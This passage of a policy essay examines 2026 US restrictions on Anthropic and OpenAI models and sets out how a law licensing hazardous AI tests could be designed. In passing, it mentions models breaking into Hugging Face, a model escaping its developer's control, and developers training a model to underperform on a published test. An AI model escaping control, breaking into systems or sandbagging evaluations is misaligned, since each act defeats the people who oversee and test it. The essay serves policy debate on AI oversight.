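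On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms set out in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if the company didn't keep its commitments or if circumstances changed.

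Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that the company sent customers' names to officials, who gave feedback. CAISI then tested the model further, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

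In early August the administration finished its voluntary framework but refused to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the contents, citing sources. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, which is a sensible condition for any hazardous test. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible, whereas a testing regulator would want to see them much earlier.

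### Licensing in all but name

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Its argument depends on the order of events, because the export controls showed every developer what could happen to a company that fell out with the government, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request it disliked. The paper warns that a president could use such power to give his own party early access to a model before an election, or to hold back one company's model while a rival in which his family had invested released its own. It does not claim that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models.

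The Trump administration denies that it grants licences. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) denied that OpenAI had received clearance: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that tests and meetings with government experts are voluntary.

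For OpenAI, this is correct on paper, since no published rule would have stopped it from launching in June. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests the company did not feel free to launch at once. For Anthropic, the official account is wrong, because the company needed a licence to export its models for 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export them.

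The June letter also interfered with testing. Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully study the company's newest models, even to repair the safeguards that had worried the government. Read literally, the letter excluded the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. A law that lets officials restrict a model should therefore let named testers keep working with it.

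### What a statute has to settle

Developers need to know in advance which tests require a licence. Under the August framework, the laboratory with the hacking test could not tell whether the government considered its model "state-of-the-art". Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published test, and the test itself might help hackers. But just as exam boards publish a syllabus without the questions, a testing law could set out which abilities matter, roughly what level requires a licence and what evidence an applicant must supply.

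When a regulator refuses a licence, it should give written reasons specific enough for the company to answer. The June letter gave no details, so Anthropic had to respond to a report that it only believed to be the cause. If the reasons are classified, the regulator could give them to company staff with security clearance and publish an outline.

Competitors should face the same rules. Just Security found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic, and notes that the Department of War had already labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Some people therefore suspected that officials were targeting it. A statute could require the regulator to repeat an alarming test on comparable models before restricting one, or within a few days of doing so in an emergency. If an older model on public sale performed just as well on the test, the regulator would have to explain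 why it was restricting only one of them. It should be particularly careful with tips from rivals, including partners such as Amazon, which works with Anthropic but also sells its own AI models.

The June order creates no right that a company can enforce in court. A company can still sue under other laws, but an ordinary lawsuit would take several times longer than a 90-day testing licence lasts. A refused applicant could instead appeal to a panel of technical experts, which would have two weeks to decide, and then to a judge. The applicant also needs one office whose decision it can challenge, but under the August framework, officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review together.

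### An agency's order or a judge's

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would restrict officials much more tightly. As The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The judge could act only on an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

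Requiring proof to a judge that a billion dollars is at stake would protect a company from a vindictive president, but it would be almost useless for stopping a test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. OpenAI's staff received an alarm about one test run on June 27, two weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, but nobody could have shown a judge then that a billion dollars was at stake.

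The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders directly. Such an order could take effect within minutes, but an official could also issue one out of spite, and the company could object only afterwards.

Whether a regulator needs a judge's approval should depend on how much harm a mistaken order would do. If halting a hacking test costs the laboratory $200,000 a month in idle staff and machines, a mistaken halt of one week costs less than $50,000. By contrast, the June letter shut down a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. A regulator could therefore stop a licensed test for seven days on its own authority, but would need a judge's approval to extend the halt if the laboratory objected. Withdrawing a released model should normally need a judge's approval first. This wouldn't always be slow, because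 American judges can issue temporary orders within hours and, in emergencies, after hearing only one side.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

In 2025, Mark and Scher considered how American courts would treat two kinds of AI rule. One would require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model, and the other would make some AI research secret, as the United States does with nuclear weapon designs.

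A testing licence in the United States would need an act of Congress. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. No agency has explicit authority over what AI models in general may be able to do, so a president could not create a testing licence by order. Export law wouldn't naturally apply to American staff testing an American model in their own building.

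Free speech law is another obstacle, because the First Amendment protects some software, though the Supreme Court has never settled how much. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, challenged a rule that required an arms-export licence to publish it. Courts sided with him, but the appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only machines read. Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble the second kind and are probably not protected, while training methods, which engineers write down and discuss, probably are.

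Even if the First Amendment did protect models, approval rules could survive. A court would probably treat them as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Such rules need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government has to justify each refusal. Secret thresholds and a letter that gives no reasons would be hard to defend under that test.

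Courts are stricter when a rule depends on what someone says. A licence condition about a model's answers on biological weapons might count as such a rule. The government would then have to show that the condition serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could succeed, and cite a 2010 case about a law against helping terrorist groups. The Supreme Court upheld the law even against people who wanted to teach the groups peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent.

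Restricting research is much riskier, because courts treat a ban on publishing as a classic prior restraint and presume it is unconstitutional unless publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet caused any comparable destruction. The break-ins of 2026 give the government more evidence, but they did far less damage than a hydrogen bomb would.

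The table applies this reasoning to four possible terms of a testing law.

| Term | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|
| Nobody may run the listed weights without a licence | Probably safe, since it limits what people do with a machine |
| The licence depends on what the model writes about weapons | Possible, if the rule is narrow and the danger is serious |
| Nobody may share training code without a licence | Doubtful, because engineers use the code to exchange ideas |
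| The regulator may stop a team from publishing its findings | Very doubtful, except for details such as working attacks |

The government could argue that a laboratory accepted the limits on publication when it accepted the licence. This may not work, because American courts don't always let the government make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a permit. A veto over publishing working attacks on unrepaired software has a fair chance of being upheld, but one over research methods that might help competitors or foreign laboratories is much more likely to be struck down, even if it would be useful.

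Licences with an end date are easier to defend than open-ended ones. The government usually has to hold a hearing before it revokes a licence, though not in an emergency, such as when it seizes diseased food. Once a licence has expired, its holder has no claim to another. Mark and Scher draw this from a 1972 case in which a university did not have to give reasons for declining to rehire a lecturer whose one-year contract had ended. A testing law should still require reasons for refusing a renewal, because the Constitution wouldn't require them. The Constitution would also do little for a company that officials had singled out, because the company would have to prove that they had no rational basis for treating it differently.

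Writing the detailed rules could take most of a year. The White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a major draft rule, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Over 240 days, the length of task that AI can complete would grow more than fourfold at the current rate measured by METR. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps, but public comment makes it harder for officials to write rules that suit a favoured company. Congress could put the licensing procedure and applicants' rights in the statute, and let the regulator quickly change only the technical thresholds.

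### Small laboratories and large ones

Critics of licensing say it protects the companies that are already ahead. Suppose an application costs $500,000, including security checks and legal fees. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research would hardly notice, but a university group with a budget of $5 million would lose a tenth of it.

The voluntary framework has already caused complaints of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), while companies outside the August meeting didn't know what it contained. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that such companies may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Fortune (2026) reports unhappiness among smaller laboratories. Being left out also spares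 them a review, so the framework may not have harmed them much yet. It would harm them more if customers started to expect government-reviewed models.

One way to spare small developers the burden of licensing is to exempt them. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But this would also exempt a small company that gets hold of a dangerous model. It would be better for testing licences to apply the same rules to everyone who runs such a model and cut the cost for those who can't afford it. The state could waive fees and let small groups use a secure public facility instead of building their own.

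A testing licence should also entrench large companies less than a release licence, because it gives nobody access to the market. It could help newcomers, since customers would give their test results more weight if a regulator had checked them. The risk of entrenchment is greater when large companies write the criteria. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Before adopting that scale, a regulator should consult people who don't work for any of these companies.

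### Too few reviewers

A licensing office can also fail because it has too few staff or because they don't understand what they are reviewing. Suppose it has eight reviewers and receives 12 applications a month, each of which takes one reviewer four weeks. The office can finish about eight a month, so the queue grows by four. After half a year 24 applications are waiting, which is three months of work. The office could avoid the queue by spending less than three weeks on each application, but it would then approve plans it had not properly understood.

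Narrowing the scope of licensing would help sooner than hiring more staff. If eight of the 12 applications are for routine tests on isolated machines, and the law requires only a notice for them, the other four need 16 weeks of work. The same eight people could do that in half their time and spend the rest on inspections.

The shortage of skill is harder to fix. If Anthropic's account is right, an official who had tried Amazon's technique on a few older models in June would have seen that it revealed nothing unusual about Fable 5. OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has since offered the government technical staff and computing power for its tests. Developers know their models best, so this help is useful, but an office that relies on it may come to see every problem as the developer does. The developer's staff could explain the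 model and fix the equipment, while officials chose the tests, ran them and wrote the conclusions. The office should pay for its own computing power, and its reviewers should have to wait a year or so before joining a company whose applications they handled.

### Private auditors

A government short of experts could license private auditors to do some of the checking. Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The MONITOR Act also relies on private verification bodies.

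Even when auditors' pay can't depend on their findings, they have a conflict of interest, because a client may not rehire an auditor who is hard on it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

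An AI regulator could copy all of this. If it repeated one audit in ten at random, an auditor who did ten a year would have about a 65% chance of being rechecked at least once that year. Randomly assigning auditors would work less well than in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and some of them already have ties to the developers.

The White House deadline for hiring external auditors is December 31, but it does not settle who is qualified, who chooses the auditor or what happens after a bad report. Auditors hired before those rules exist may work under terms their clients wrote. Whatever the terms, private auditors should only advise on a licence, and the decision to grant one should stay with officials, whom applicants and the public can take to court.

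### Tests that move abroad

The hacking test needs so little computing that a laboratory that couldn't get a licence in one country could run it in another within a week, though training runs are much harder to move.

Export controls can block this route for a closed American model. Under American rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. That is how the June letter could cover Anthropic's foreign staff. If the weights needed an export licence, the laboratory could not lawfully send them to a London office without one. The rules can do little about models from other countries. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. The August framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download and test in any country that allows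 it.

A country gains little by refusing a hazardous test if the test goes ahead abroad and the model then breaks into the country's computers. Regulators could require every applicant to disclose earlier refusals, and could share their reasons for refusing with one another. A law could also apply to companies' conduct overseas, as the American ban on bribing foreign officials does, so that a developer could not use a foreign subsidiary to run a test that its home regulator had refused. Neither measure would stop a foreign company that has its own model and whose government allows the test.

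Regulators shouldn't automatically copy one another's refusals, because some will be political. Each regulator should read the reasons for a refusal and decide for itself. If it finds the plan safe, the researchers it oversees should be free to run the test.

Foreign testers also need protection when a government restricts a model for everyone abroad. Sobhan reports that after the June letter, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Allied governments could agree that named public laboratories, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would keep secure access for testing during a restriction. The laboratories could then check whether the danger was real and whether their own countries' computers were exposed to it.
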